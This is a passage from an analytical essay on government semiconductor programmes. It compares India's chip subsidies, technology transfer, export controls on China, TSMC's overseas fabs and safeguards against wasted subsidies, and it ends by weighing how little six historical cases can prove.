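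In the Lok Sabha's *Electronic Chip Manufacturing Units* (2020), the government blamed poor power and water supplies, expensive finance and the lack of assured customers, among other causes. Bad infrastructure probably helped keep experienced chipmakers away, but it does not explain why these two groups failed, because neither got far enough to need much electricity.

Global overcapacity is a better explanation, especially for SemIndia, which was looking for money when the financial crisis hit. Private investors had little reason to back a newcomer while established foundries were barely profitable. But China faced the same market in 2014 and expanded anyway, because the state was willing to bear the losses. India's offer left most of the risk with private sponsors, so India needed sponsors who could survive losses.

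Samsung could cover its early losses from its other businesses. Hindustan SMC, whose founder was a venture capitalist, instead hoped that foreign financial institutions would pay for most of its plant. Jaiprakash was a large company, but it also planned to borrow from banks. It had never made chips, and the executive who discussed its fab with Business Today was the chief operating officer of its education business.

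The technology partners had little money at stake. *Tower bids to build 300-mm wafer fab in India* (Clarke, 2012) cites reports that Tower was to contribute know-how rather than cash. Philips, by contrast, paid cash for more than a quarter of TSMC. The partners' reluctance to invest was probably as much a result of the projects' poor prospects as a cause of their failure, since a chipmaker that expected an Indian fab to be profitable would have wanted shares in it.

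Weak sponsors therefore best explain why the second attempt failed, but not why stronger companies stayed away. Reliance had plenty of capital and still dropped its plan. The terms seem to have been too poor for established companies that risked losing a lot, so the remaining applicants were companies with little to lose.

### Paying half the cost

In December 2021 the government announced a new programme with a budget of 760 billion rupees, about $10 billion, and set up the India Semiconductor Mission to run it. Weeks earlier it was still offering a 25% subsidy (Rajya Sabha, 2021). Under the new rules, as revised in October 2022, the government pays half the cost of a fab, in step with the company's own spending (*Guidelines for Modified Scheme for setting up of Semiconductor Fabs in India*, 2023). Under the 2007 package, companies had to spend the money first and then claim part of it back.

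The first three applicants for fabs failed much as their predecessors had. One of them, ISMC, relied on Tower, which could not sign while Intel was trying to buy it. Another, a $19.5 billion venture between the Indian mining group Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn, wanted to license technology from STMicroelectronics. The government asked STMicroelectronics to take a stake, but the company wanted the Indian market to mature first, according to a source cited in Vengattil, Kalra and Lee's *Ismc's India Chip Plan Stalls After Tower*. Tower and STMicroelectronics had also been partners in the 2014 groups, and doubling the grant had not made them more willing to invest.

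In February 2024 the government approved a fab that Tata would build in Gujarat with the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip. States add their own subsidies to the central one. Gujarat adds 40% of what the central government pays, or another 20% of the cost, according to Bhandari's *India's Semiconductor Mission* (2025). The table assumes that every subsidy applies to the whole cost of the plant, and leaves out tax breaks and any state aid in 2014.

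| Project | Grants | Interest-free loan | Left for the sponsor to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiprakash, 2014 | 25% | 15% | 60%, or $3.4 billion |
| Hindustan SMC, 2014 | 25% | 18% | 57%, or $2.7 billion |
| Tata, 2024 | 70% | None assumed | 30%, or about $3 billion |

Tata has to find about as much money as the earlier sponsors had to, but it can afford to. Each rupee of its own also pays for more of the plant, 3.3 rupees' worth compared with 1.7 for Jaiprakash, which would have had to repay the loan as well. The larger subsidy probably helped to attract a stronger sponsor, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Tata's chairman had announced the group's interest in chips in August 2021, during the global shortage and four months before the new programme.

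### What India makes now

By September 2026 the government had approved 12 projects, and five were in commercial production (Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*, 2026). Those five projects all package chips. The costs below come from *India's chip push* (Firoz, 2026), Rediff's *Parliament Panel Criticizes IT Ministry for Semiconductor Fund Underutilisation*, and cabinet announcements such as PMIndia's *Cabinet approves semiconductor manufacturing units in Odisha, Punjab and Andhra Pradesh*.

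| Project | State | Cost, billion rupees | Commercial production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wafer fabrication** | | | |
| Tata and Powerchip (silicon) | Gujarat | 915 | Not yet |
| SiCSem (silicon carbide) | Odisha | Part of 46 | Not yet |
| Crystal Matrix (gallium nitride, for displays) | Gujarat | Part of 39 | Not yet |
| **Packaging and testing** | | | |
| Micron | Gujarat | 225 | Since February 2026 |
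| Kaynes | Gujarat | 33 | Since March 2026 |
| CG Semi | Gujarat | 76 | Since July 2026 |
| CDIL | Punjab | Part of 46 | Since September 2026 |
| Suchi Semicon | Gujarat | Part of 39 | Since September 2026 |
| Tata | Assam | 271 | Not yet |
| HCL and Foxconn | Uttar Pradesh | 37 | Not yet |
| 3D Glass Solutions | Odisha | Part of 46 | Not yet |
| ASIP | Andhra Pradesh | Part of 46 | Not yet |

The four projects marked "part of 46" together cost 46 billion rupees, and the two marked "part of 39" together cost 39 billion. Tata's fab accounts for 56% of all planned investment, and the five working plants account for a little over a fifth.

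The packaging plants are an achievement. CG Semi went from groundbreaking to commercial production in 27 months (IANS, *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*, 2026) and can package 200 million chips a year (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026). But official descriptions can make packaging sound like chipmaking. The government lists the HCL and Foxconn plant's capacity as 20,000 wafers a month, although it classifies the plant as a packaging unit, which works on wafers made elsewhere.

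The government is still slow to pay out money. It budgeted 70 billion rupees for chip and display plants and later cut the sum to 4.3 billion because companies were taking so long to meet the conditions for payment. The same kind of condition kept public money out of the 2014 projects, so slow payment is not necessarily the failure of execution that an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) describes.

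In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees. It pays 35% of the cost of fabs that make compound semiconductors, sensors or photonic chips, instead of half. Applicants for these fabs must already own or license technology proven in production, according to the India Semiconductor Mission. They must also have had revenue of at least 2 billion rupees in one of the past three years, counting group companies and joint ventures. A start-up such as Hindustan SMC could not meet that rule without a bigger partner.

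## Can a country build a chip industry without foreign technology?

Few Indian companies own the proven technology that some of India's new subsidies require, so most applicants will have to license it from abroad. Earlier newcomers to the chip industry did the same. Goldberg and colleagues compared how the industry began in several countries and found none outside the United States where it developed without substantial foreign technology. They consider foreign technology as important as state support.

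The finding rests on a handful of countries, and Goldberg and colleagues do not say how much foreign technology counts as substantial. Failed projects also had foreign technology. China's Project 908 used technology from the American company Lucent, and Hindustan SMC had STMicroelectronics as a partner. Foreign technology seems to be necessary, but it does not guarantee that a project will succeed.

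### How the technology travels

| Channel | Example | What the recipient must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | RCA's process for ITRI, Micron's designs for Samsung | Engineers who can run the process, and a plant |
| Joint venture | NEC and Hua Hong in Shanghai | Staff who know what to ask for, and enough control to insist on it |
| Foreign-owned plant | TSMC in Arizona and Japan | Suppliers good enough to sell to it, and local firms that its engineers might join |
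| Hired engineers | Samsung's recruits in Silicon Valley | Money for salaries, and a fab where they can use what they know |
| Equipment suppliers | Nikon and Canon | Process engineers who can make hundreds of steps work together |
| Demanding customers | Intel's 1988 order from TSMC | A working plant that is nearly good enough |

Foreign technology helps less when the recipient is too weak to use it well, as in Project 908. Li explains in *If Tech Transfers Didn't Build China's Chip Industry, What Did?* that officials gave Lucent's technology for advanced communication chips to a company that made simple components for consumer electronics. In projects like this, Chinese managers often handed control to foreign partners who understood the work better. ITRI's engineers, by contrast, were trained well enough to make RCA's process work within months.

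A government can also bargain for its firms. In the 1950s Japan's industry ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology and guaranteed their payments. Goldberg and colleagues report that the ministry forced changes in favour of the Japanese firm in 40% of the agreements it reviewed. Korea's chaebol spread their risk, with the three largest chipmakers forming 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985.

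Firms also acquire technology without its owner's consent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks* lists cyber espionage among the ways Chinese firms have sought it. This can harm the firm if the owner finds out. TSMC sued SMIC for infringing its patents and stealing trade secrets, and although the two companies settled, SMIC's growth never recovered, according to Li.

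### Why owners agree to share

The most willing sellers have been companies with little to lose. RCA sold ITRI an old process, and Micron was a small company when it licensed its memory designs to Samsung. CXMT, China's DRAM maker, built on patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory company. Successful companies were more careful. Japanese chipmakers, then the world leaders, shared much less with the Koreans than American firms did because they expected the Koreans to become rivals. Samsung did become a rival to Micron, which asked the American government for tariffs on Samsung's chips in 1992, according to Bown and Wang.

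American antitrust policy made technology easier to get. AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents to other firms. Fear of further cases also kept AT&T and IBM from selling many of their chips to outsiders, so they had less reason to worry that a licensee would take their customers.

Alliances mattered too. Japan, Korea and Taiwan all depended for their defence on the United States, which allowed its companies to sell them technology. Goldberg and colleagues find it hard to imagine the three countries succeeding without this access. However, the effect of the alliances is difficult to separate from that of willing sellers, because all three countries had both.

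Finally, a technology's owner may share it to get into a market. Korea's communications ministry bought most of the country's telephone exchanges, so it could persuade suppliers such as Sweden's Ericsson to transfer some of their switching technology and train staff at ETRI, the public institute.

### Did China lack bargaining power?

China used its market in the same way for cars and trains, but much less for chips. John Minnich attributes the difference to China's place in world trade. A carmaker that refuses to share technology loses its Chinese customers. If a chipmaker refuses and its chips go into phones that China exports, it loses only a place to assemble the phones, and China loses the assembly jobs.

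*Assessing the Strengths and Limitations of China's Technology Transfer Policies*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, describes Minnich's evidence. He read more than 500 pages of Chinese regulations and counted the rules that pressed foreign firms to share technology, such as limits on foreign ownership and requirements to buy local parts. The number rose from 53 in 2002 to 339 in 2012, and strategic industries accounted for 85% of the increase. Within those industries, the expected number of rules fell from four to almost none as the share of imports meant for processing and re-export approached 100%.

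This is good evidence of when China made demands, but not of how much technology it received. Li also describes an earlier period, from the late 1970s to 1999, when China did ask chip companies for technology in return for market access. Two state-owned firms and four joint ventures were the main beneficiaries, and none became globally competitive. Li attributes this to foreign partners having no reason to teach a future competitor and to state-owned firms having too little control over their own decisions. Only the first explanation fits Minnich's argument.

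Taiwan and Korea are harder for Minnich's argument to explain. Their home markets were small and they exported most of their electronics, yet both got the technology they needed by paying weak sellers for it. A large home market is therefore only one way to obtain technology. Minnich's argument explains why China could not use its market this way, but not why it remained behind. China probably also lagged because it invested less. SMIC invested about $700 million a year between 2005 and 2013, while TSMC's annual investment grew from $2 billion to $10 billion.

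*Divide and Conquer* (Minnich, 2026) puts more weight on the sellers. It argues that a state can play foreign companies off against each other when there are many of them and the weaker ones badly need new markets. If this is right, China's large home market will help it get the technology for ordinary chips, which many companies can supply, but will do little to get it the most advanced lithography, which only ASML supplies.

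### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to cut China off from advanced chip technology, which makes China the hardest case for the finding. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restrict sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and flash memory with 128 or more layers. Americans also need a licence to help Chinese fabs make these logic and memory chips.

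Most of the later changes in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The two for 2026 come from the law firms Miller & Chevalier and Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wider limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools; 140 more Chinese entities on the trade blacklist | Tighter |
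| May to July 2025 | Licences for chip-design software, dropped when China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets | Tighter, then looser |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD may sell certain AI chips in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some advanced chips instead of near-automatic refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms remotely, and stricter checks by foundries | Tighter |

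The foundry checks matter most for Chinese chip designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that foundries must presume certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. Under the new rule, foundries have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent is based in some countries.

Even so, China still had a great deal of access to foreign technology in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists older technology, materials, some advanced tools under licence and training for Chinese staff. CXMT was not on the blacklist, so it could buy American machines, and it had reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips to fall outside the 2022 limits. Companies often had time to stockpile because new rules took months to write and temporary licences sometimes allowed sales to continue after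 that. The United States has also accused Chinese companies of passing restricted equipment to SMIC.

Goldberg (2024), in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, predicted that export controls would slow China because they had effectively cut it off from advanced foreign technology. That overstates the controls' reach, because they left gaps. CXMT grew with state money and American tools, so its growth is weaker evidence than it seems that a country can build a chip industry without foreign technology.

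China cannot refute the historical finding, because its industry has already absorbed decades of foreign technology. It could refute the stronger claim that a country cannot reach the frontier without continuing access to foreign technology. The clearest evidence would be a fab that makes 5-nanometre chips in volume, with yields close to TSMC's, using Chinese lithography machines. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips do not meet this standard because SMIC made them with imported lithography machines. Sales by Chinese toolmakers to fabs in countries that can also buy American and Dutch equipment would be weaker evidence, but easier to observe. China had not produced either kind of evidence by late 2026.

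### TSMC in Arizona

A country can instead invite the owner of the technology to build a plant. The US CHIPS Act set aside about $39 billion for these and similar projects, and added a tax credit worth a quarter of the investment. Firms that accept the money cannot expand advanced production in China for ten years.

Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC was in line for $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three Arizona fabs expected to cost $65 billion. The grants and a tax credit together could cover about 35% of that cost. According to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026), TSMC has since raised its planned investment to $265 billion. The grants are only 2.5% of the new total, which suggests that customer demand now matters more than the grants, though the tax credit grows with the investment.

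The first fab began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. This was slow by Taiwanese standards but slightly ahead of the schedule published by NIST, the agency in charge of the grants. Fortune reported that early yields were higher than in Taiwan, while TSMC calls them comparable. TSMC had been making closely related chips in Taiwan since 2020, so it had already solved most of the problems.

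Goldberg infers from this that firms keep what they learn and can apply it in new locations. If so, an experienced producer's new plant would start well down the learning curve. The Arizona yields are better evidence for this than her estimates, which are weak support because the survey behind them treats each country as a single firm.

The plant also makes money. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reports that the plant's revenue passed NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3% of TSMC's total, and that its profit was a little under NT$19 billion. This profit may be overstated if TSMC does not charge the plant fully for research done in Taiwan.

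TSMC's second Arizona fab should start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC brought the date forward from 2028 at the request of American customers. But TSMC began making such chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The City of Phoenix expects Arizona eventually to have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

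Arizona has gained a trained workforce, but TSMC still develops its processes mainly in Taiwan. Some AI chips made in Arizona are sent to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Until that plant opens, a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt the supply of those chips.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan's government promised up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, more than a third of its cost, and up to ¥732 billion for a second. The first fab opened in February 2024 (DIGITIMES, *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)*, 2026) and began volume production at the end of that year. TSMC owns most of the company that runs it. The fab makes older kinds of chip that Japanese carmakers and Sony need, so it was a less ambitious technology transfer than TSMC's Arizona project.

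The second fab will be more advanced, as TSMC is preparing to make 3-nanometre chips there, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*. An earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, and construction had resumed by the next day, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC*. A plant in Japan protects buyers against a blockade of Taiwan better than against natural disasters.

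Chip output on Kyushu, the island where Kumamoto lies, has risen 60% since TSMC announced its expansion there. But *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that local companies have won only a limited share of the extra spending. Japan has some of the world's best makers of chip materials and equipment, but many are based outside Kyushu, so the country has probably gained more than the region. A country without such suppliers should expect to gain less, as Korea found with its foreign-owned assembly plants in the 1960s.

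### Intel's American plants

Intel drew on the same American law as TSMC but had to rely on its own technology. In November 2024 the government awarded it up to $7.86 billion for plants in four states, more than TSMC's grant. Intel lost nearly $19 billion that year. It postponed its first Ohio fab, which it had hoped to open in 2025, to 2030 or 2031. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants and military chip funding into about 10% of Intel's shares.

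Both companies were building in Arizona with access to the same workers and tax credit, so American conditions alone cannot explain the difference. TSMC brought a process it had run for years and existing customers such as Apple. Intel had to finish a new process, 18A, and persuade other companies to trust it as a foundry. It began making 18A chips in Arizona in late 2025. Its plants are still the better test of whether the United States can make advanced chips with its own technology, though even Intel buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML.

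## What stops subsidised chipmakers from wasting the money?

When Intel postponed its first Ohio fab by at least five years, the American government still held billions of dollars of unpaid grants. Instead of withholding the money, it exchanged it for Intel shares. The shares may turn out to be a good investment, but the deal also shows how hard it is for a government to stop paying.

Officials know less than the firm about why it is losing money, because a price slump, a slow start and bad management can all look the same in the accounts. After each loss the firm can ask for more, and the request sounds reasonable because a half-equipped fab is worth little and a finished one might be worth a lot. Closing the fab would put people out of work and embarrass whoever approved the project, while the cost of carrying on is spread over all taxpayers.

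The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, but economists now apply the idea to market economies too. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other problems in which someone cannot make a believable promise about a later decision. The expectation does harm before the firm has lost any money, because it affects which project the firm chooses.

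Suppose a firm has $1 billion and can build one of two fabs. An ordinary fab is certain to return $1.3 billion. An ambitious one has an even chance of returning $2 billion. Otherwise it stalls half-built, and finishing it costs another $1 billion but brings in only $0.8 billion. Closing a stalled fab costs local workers and suppliers $0.4 billion.

| What the firm builds | Firm's average gain | Taxpayers' average cost | Country's average gain |
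|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fab | $0.3 billion | Nothing | $0.3 billion |
| Ambitious fab, no rescue | Nothing | Nothing | −$0.2 billion |
| Ambitious fab, state pays to finish it | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |

A firm builds the ambitious fab if it expects a rescue and the ordinary one if it doesn't. Officials have good reason to pay for the rescue, because by then finishing the fab costs the country $0.2 billion and closing it costs $0.4 billion. The firm can foresee this when it chooses which fab to build, so announcing in advance that there will be no rescue helps only if the firm believes it.

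### Letting outsiders judge

A government can make its support depend on the judgement of people who know more than officials do and who lose money if they are wrong. The economist Alice Amsden argued in 1989 that Korea had used export customers in this way. The state gave firms cheap loans and protection and demanded results in return, above all exports, an arrangement she called reciprocal control. *Industria de Semicondutores, Estado e Política Industrial* (Niemeyer Neto, 2025) applies her argument to Korean memory chips and credits the state's discipline with much of their success. The argument fits the loans of the 1970s better than it fits DRAM, because the state gave Samsung little direct help during its years of losses and so had little to withhold.

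Firms can also use profits from a protected home market to sell exports at a loss. If a chip costs $8 to make and sells for $10 at home, a firm that sells two at home can sell a third abroad for $5 and still make $1 overall. World Trade Organization rules now forbid most countries from tying subsidies to exports. A government could instead judge firms by their sales to local buyers who are free to import.

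A simpler test is to require firms to match public money with private money. SEMATECH's members paid about half its costs, and India required sponsors to raise their own money first, which protected the treasury when they failed to raise it. Firms can get round this requirement by promising money they never pay, as Wuhan HSMC's private owner did, or by finding a nominally private investor that the state owns.

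Chipmakers can also inflate the costs they claim, for instance by having a friendly supplier overcharge and return the difference. If a plant really costs $1 billion, a firm would have to claim $4 billion to avoid paying anything itself under a 25% subsidy, $2 billion under a 50% subsidy, and only $1.43 billion under a 70% subsidy. Generous subsidies therefore need much stricter auditing.

A foreign partner that buys shares is a better judge of a chip project than most local investors, since it usually knows the technology. Philips's stake in TSMC reassured Taiwanese investors for this reason. But a partner may also earn its money back through income such as licence fees. One that pays $100 million for shares and collects $40 million a year in fees recovers its stake in two and a half years, even if the fab never makes a profit. Officials should therefore subtract such fees from the partner's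 investment when judging how much it has at risk, or make the fees depend on the fab's sales.

Finally, the state can take shares it can sell. Taiwan sold its whole stake in UMC, and TSMC's 1994 listing gave the government a market price for its holding. That price is less useful if the buyers are other state bodies or, as may happen with China's memory makers, investors who expect a rescue.

### Relying on officials

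Other safeguards work only if officials act on bad news. One is payment by milestone, in which the government releases money only as the project reaches agreed stages. Korea's 4M DRAM project used a version of this. Firms will prefer milestones that are easy to reach, and if a contract requires only "a working chip", a firm can meet it with one good chip among a thousand bad ones. The Korean plan's target for its last year was a 20% yield, which is harder to fake, especially if a customer does the testing. Milestones achieve nothing if officials keep moving them, as Indian officials did for companies holding letters of intent.

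Supporting several rivals lets officials compare their results. If three memory makers lose money in the same slump, low prices are probably the cause, but if one does much worse than the others, its managers are probably at fault. The state can also let one firm fail without losing the industry. However, the firms may coordinate what they tell officials, and splitting the money can leave all of them too small, as happened to Taiwan's memory makers. Korea gave up part of this safeguard in 1999, when it pressed Hyundai to take over LG's chip business.

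Lawmakers can easily set an end date for a subsidy, but they can also easily postpone it. Japan's VLSI project did stop after four years, but Congress first funded SEMATECH for five years and ended up paying for eight. A firm that expects an extension has little reason to prepare for the end date, and may even let its condition worsen, because a firm about to close has a stronger case for more money.

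### Korea's heavy-industry drive

The strongest statistical evidence that targeted support can work comes from Korea in the 1970s. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government feared an American troop withdrawal and wanted the industries it would need to make weapons. Firms in these sectors got tax breaks, duty-free imports and policy loans at interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

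*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) uses industrial surveys to measure how the gap between targeted and other industries changed after 1972, the last year before the drive. Lane assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the policy, and adjusts for differences in wages, plant size, material costs and productivity before 1973. The estimates below are averages for 1973 to 1986, compared with industries outside the drive.

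| Effect on targeted industries | About 280 narrow industries, data from 1970 | About 90 broad industries, data from 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31%, not statistically significant |
| Value added per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The gains lasted after the support ended. Targeted industries also became about 11 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage in exports, meaning they made up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. Industries that bought from the targeted sectors also grew faster, but those that supplied them did not.

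Lane's main difficulty is that the government did not choose the six sectors at random. Planners had studied Japan's path and looked for industries within Korea's reach. Lane found similar results when comparing Korea's industries with the same industries in other countries, so a worldwide boom in steel or ships cannot explain them. It is harder to rule out that Korea was ready for these industries anyway, although the World Bank refused to finance a steel mill at the time because it saw no Korean advantage in steel.

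Lane did not measure the drive's cost or its effect on the whole economy. Cheap loans can double an industry's output without making the country richer, and productivity rose far less than output did. The drive did well on two of the tests used for chip programmes, market share and survival, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it passed the net-benefit test.

The study is only indirect evidence about chips. Little of the drive's money went to chipmaking, and the data end in 1986, when Samsung was still losing money on DRAMs. The estimates also don't separate the effect of discipline from that of cheap credit, because firms were subject to both at once. They are more useful on end dates, because they show that industries could keep their gains after support stopped. But Korea's government had not planned to stop, so the drive is poor evidence that governments will end support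 on time.

### Subsidies and productivity in China

Research on China is much less encouraging. Since 2007, companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive, which grew from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) estimated how much each company sold relative to the labour, assets and materials it used, compared with others in its industry. They then checked which companies got subsidies and what happened to them afterwards.

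Subsidies went to larger and more profitable companies, but not to more productive ones. Companies tended to receive more after their productivity had fallen, and their productivity fell slightly further afterwards. Grants meant for research or better equipment made no measurable difference. Employment rose a little in the year of a subsidy and dropped the year after, which suggests some companies may have hired people to qualify and then let them go.

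Some firms also hire brokers, who find subsidies, write the applications and take a share of any money awarded. Managers in these firms may not know what a particular subsidy was for. Branstetter and colleagues cite other work on a Chinese tax break for companies that spend enough on research, which found that a substantial part of the reported spending was ordinary spending relabelled as research.

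Other studies of Chinese subsidies have mixed results. *Picking winners in China* finds that subsidies encouraged innovation in high-technology industries but lowered firms' economic performance. Research that Branstetter and colleagues review found that shipbuilding subsidies won China a larger share of the world market but brought little long-term profit or innovation, and cost more than the benefits were worth. Two teams studied the same state fund for small technology firms. One compared recipients with similar firms and found that recipients had more patents and exports. The other used the fund's internal records to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no gain in patents or survival. The second comparison is more convincing, because firms on either side of a cut-off should be nearly alike.

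These findings are a good reason to doubt cash grants to big companies, but they show little about chips. The subsidy data leave out cheap loans and state equity, so they miss the Big Fund's investments. Branstetter and colleagues measure a company's capital by its total assets. This measure, like yearly profits, makes a young fab look bad when its owner is most likely to get a subsidy. The study also follows each subsidy for only two years after the company receives it, and Samsung's early DRAM business would have looked like a failure over a period that short.

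### Telling patience from waste

Strict rules can end good projects too early. A rule against financing a fourth year of losses would have closed Samsung's memory business shortly before the shortage that made it rich. Some technologies need even longer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, used in ASML's most advanced machines, took decades to develop. Harjani points out that Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought into ASML in the 2010s because they expected to need it. The three companies were as patient as any government, but they knew the technology and were risking their own money.

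In some funds, a few winners may pay for many failures, as Goldberg and colleagues argue, but *Picking winners in China* looked for signs of such large benefits from subsidised firms and found none. The argument is also dangerous for a ministry, because officials can use it to excuse any loss as long as the funding continues.

Profit is a poor guide in the early years, so officials should look at whether the firm is catching up. Suppose two subsidised memory makers each lose $14 million in their third year, but Firm A makes 28 million chips and Firm B makes 10 million.

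| Year | Market price | Leader's unit cost | Firm A's unit cost | Firm B's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.60 | $2.60 | $3.20 |
| 3 | $1.20 | $1.30 | $1.70 | $2.60 |

By the third year even the leader is losing money, so a loss alone is no reason to end a firm's subsidy. Firm A's costs have fallen from twice the leader's to 1.3 times, and it probably deserves more time. Firm B has cut its costs by 35%, but they are still twice the leader's. The state should stop paying Firm B unless its managers can explain what will change.

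Officials rarely know these costs, but they can use rougher measures. Large customers test chips from several suppliers and know which are worse, and independent engineers can measure a fab's yields. The dates of new products are public. At the end of 1986, when Samsung's losses were near their worst, anyone could have seen from these dates that it had halved its lag in developing DRAMs. That was a sound reason to wait, though it didn't guarantee a profit, since Samsung still needed prices to recover.

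Before it pays anything, the government should write down how it will measure the project's progress and which results would end its support. A body that had no part in approving the project should then check the project's results, because the officials who approved it will find reasons to keep funding it.

Making closure cheaper also helps. In the example of the two fabs, the state rescues the stalled one because closing it would cost $0.4 billion and finishing it only $0.2 billion. If another chipmaker had agreed in advance to take over the building and most of the staff, closure might cost $0.1 billion. Refusing a rescue would then be cheaper, and the firm would have good reason to believe that the government would refuse.

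## Which factors predicted success, and how sure can we be?

Safeguards limit losses from bad projects, but officials would rather identify those projects before funding them. The histories of the six programmes suggest eight things they could have checked at the start. In the table, Taiwan's column describes TSMC, and India's describes the two groups that received letters of intent in 2014. Support that can outlast a downturn may come from the state or a parent company.

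| | Japan, 1976 | Korea, 1983 | Taiwan, 1987 | United States, 1987 | China, 2014 | India, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to near-frontier technology | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | On paper |
| Capable firm with its own money at risk | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Market test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| Support that can outlast a downturn | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
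| Modest first target | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reliable infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Market opening | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Size of subsidy | Small | Unclear | Medium | Medium | Very large | Large offer, nothing paid |
| **Result** | Led in memory, project's part uncertain | Lasting lead in memory | Lasting lead in foundry | Toolmakers recovered, wider effect uncertain | Real growth, targets missed | No fab |

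The row on firms matches the results best. In Japan, Korea and the United States, established companies paid much of the cost and knew how to use state support. TSMC was new, but it had experienced staff and cash from Philips. China had some capable chipmakers that relied largely on state money, and India's sponsors had neither the money nor the experience.

Market tests match the results less well, because India had one of the strictest and still got no fab. A test can screen out weak sponsors but cannot supply a strong one. Korea's market opening came only in 1986, three years after Samsung had committed itself, so nobody could have counted it in the project's favor at the start.

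The size of the subsidy did not predict success. Public money made up about 4% of one Korean chipmaker's investment in the late 1980s and 48% of TSMC's starting capital, and both Korea and Taiwan became leaders. India did not, though it offered grants and loans worth about 40% of each plant's cost. The type of firm did not predict success either. K-Developedia's *From Policy to Power* contrasts Korea's reliance on conglomerates with Taiwan's many smaller companies, and both approaches worked.

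### Why six cases prove little

Some factors have nothing to do with chips, such as whether the industry minister's surname has an even number of letters. Such a factor has a 50% chance of matching each programme's result, so the probability that it matches all six is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. But researchers test more than one factor, and each additional factor raises the chance that at least one will match all six by luck.

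People test many possible factors, so one may fit the six results by chance. *The Making of East Asia's Electronics Champions* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2021) attributes success to ambition, autonomy, accountability and adaptability. *Semiconductor Nationalism and its Implications for Malaysia* (2024), from the Malaysian think tank REFSA, lists three factors and splits one of them into six elements. Thorbecke's *Strengthening semiconductor manufacturing* draws seven lessons. With the eight in the table, that makes 28 candidates, some of them overlapping, and reading more papers would soon bring the number to 40. An irrelevant factor with an even chance of matching each result has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. Among 40 such factors, about 0.6 would match all six on average, and if the factors are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one does is 47%. Writers can usually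 explain away a single mismatch, and if they do, about four of the 40 would pass.

Combining factors makes chance matches more common. Suppose three programmes succeeded and three failed, and we look for pairs of factors that were both present in every success and never both present in a failure. Forty factors make 780 pairs, and about five of those would fit by chance.

These sums assume that whoever fills in the table doesn't know how each programme ended. Everybody does, and the facts leave room for choice:

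- Cherif and colleagues put the state's share of the VLSI project at 60%, but METI's figures make it 40%. On the higher figure, the firms risked less than half the money.
- REFSA finds no significant window of opportunity in Taiwan's case, then writes that Taiwan benefited from the chip war between the United States and Japan.
- Cherif and colleagues cite an estimate that TSMC was only nine months behind Intel in 1988. Morris Chang had thought ITRI about three years behind the leaders shortly before.
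- Lane puts the discount on Korea's policy loans in the 1970s at about five percentage points. Cherif and colleagues cite an estimate for export loans that implies a gap of more than 36 points, perhaps because it uses a much dearer kind of private loan as the benchmark.

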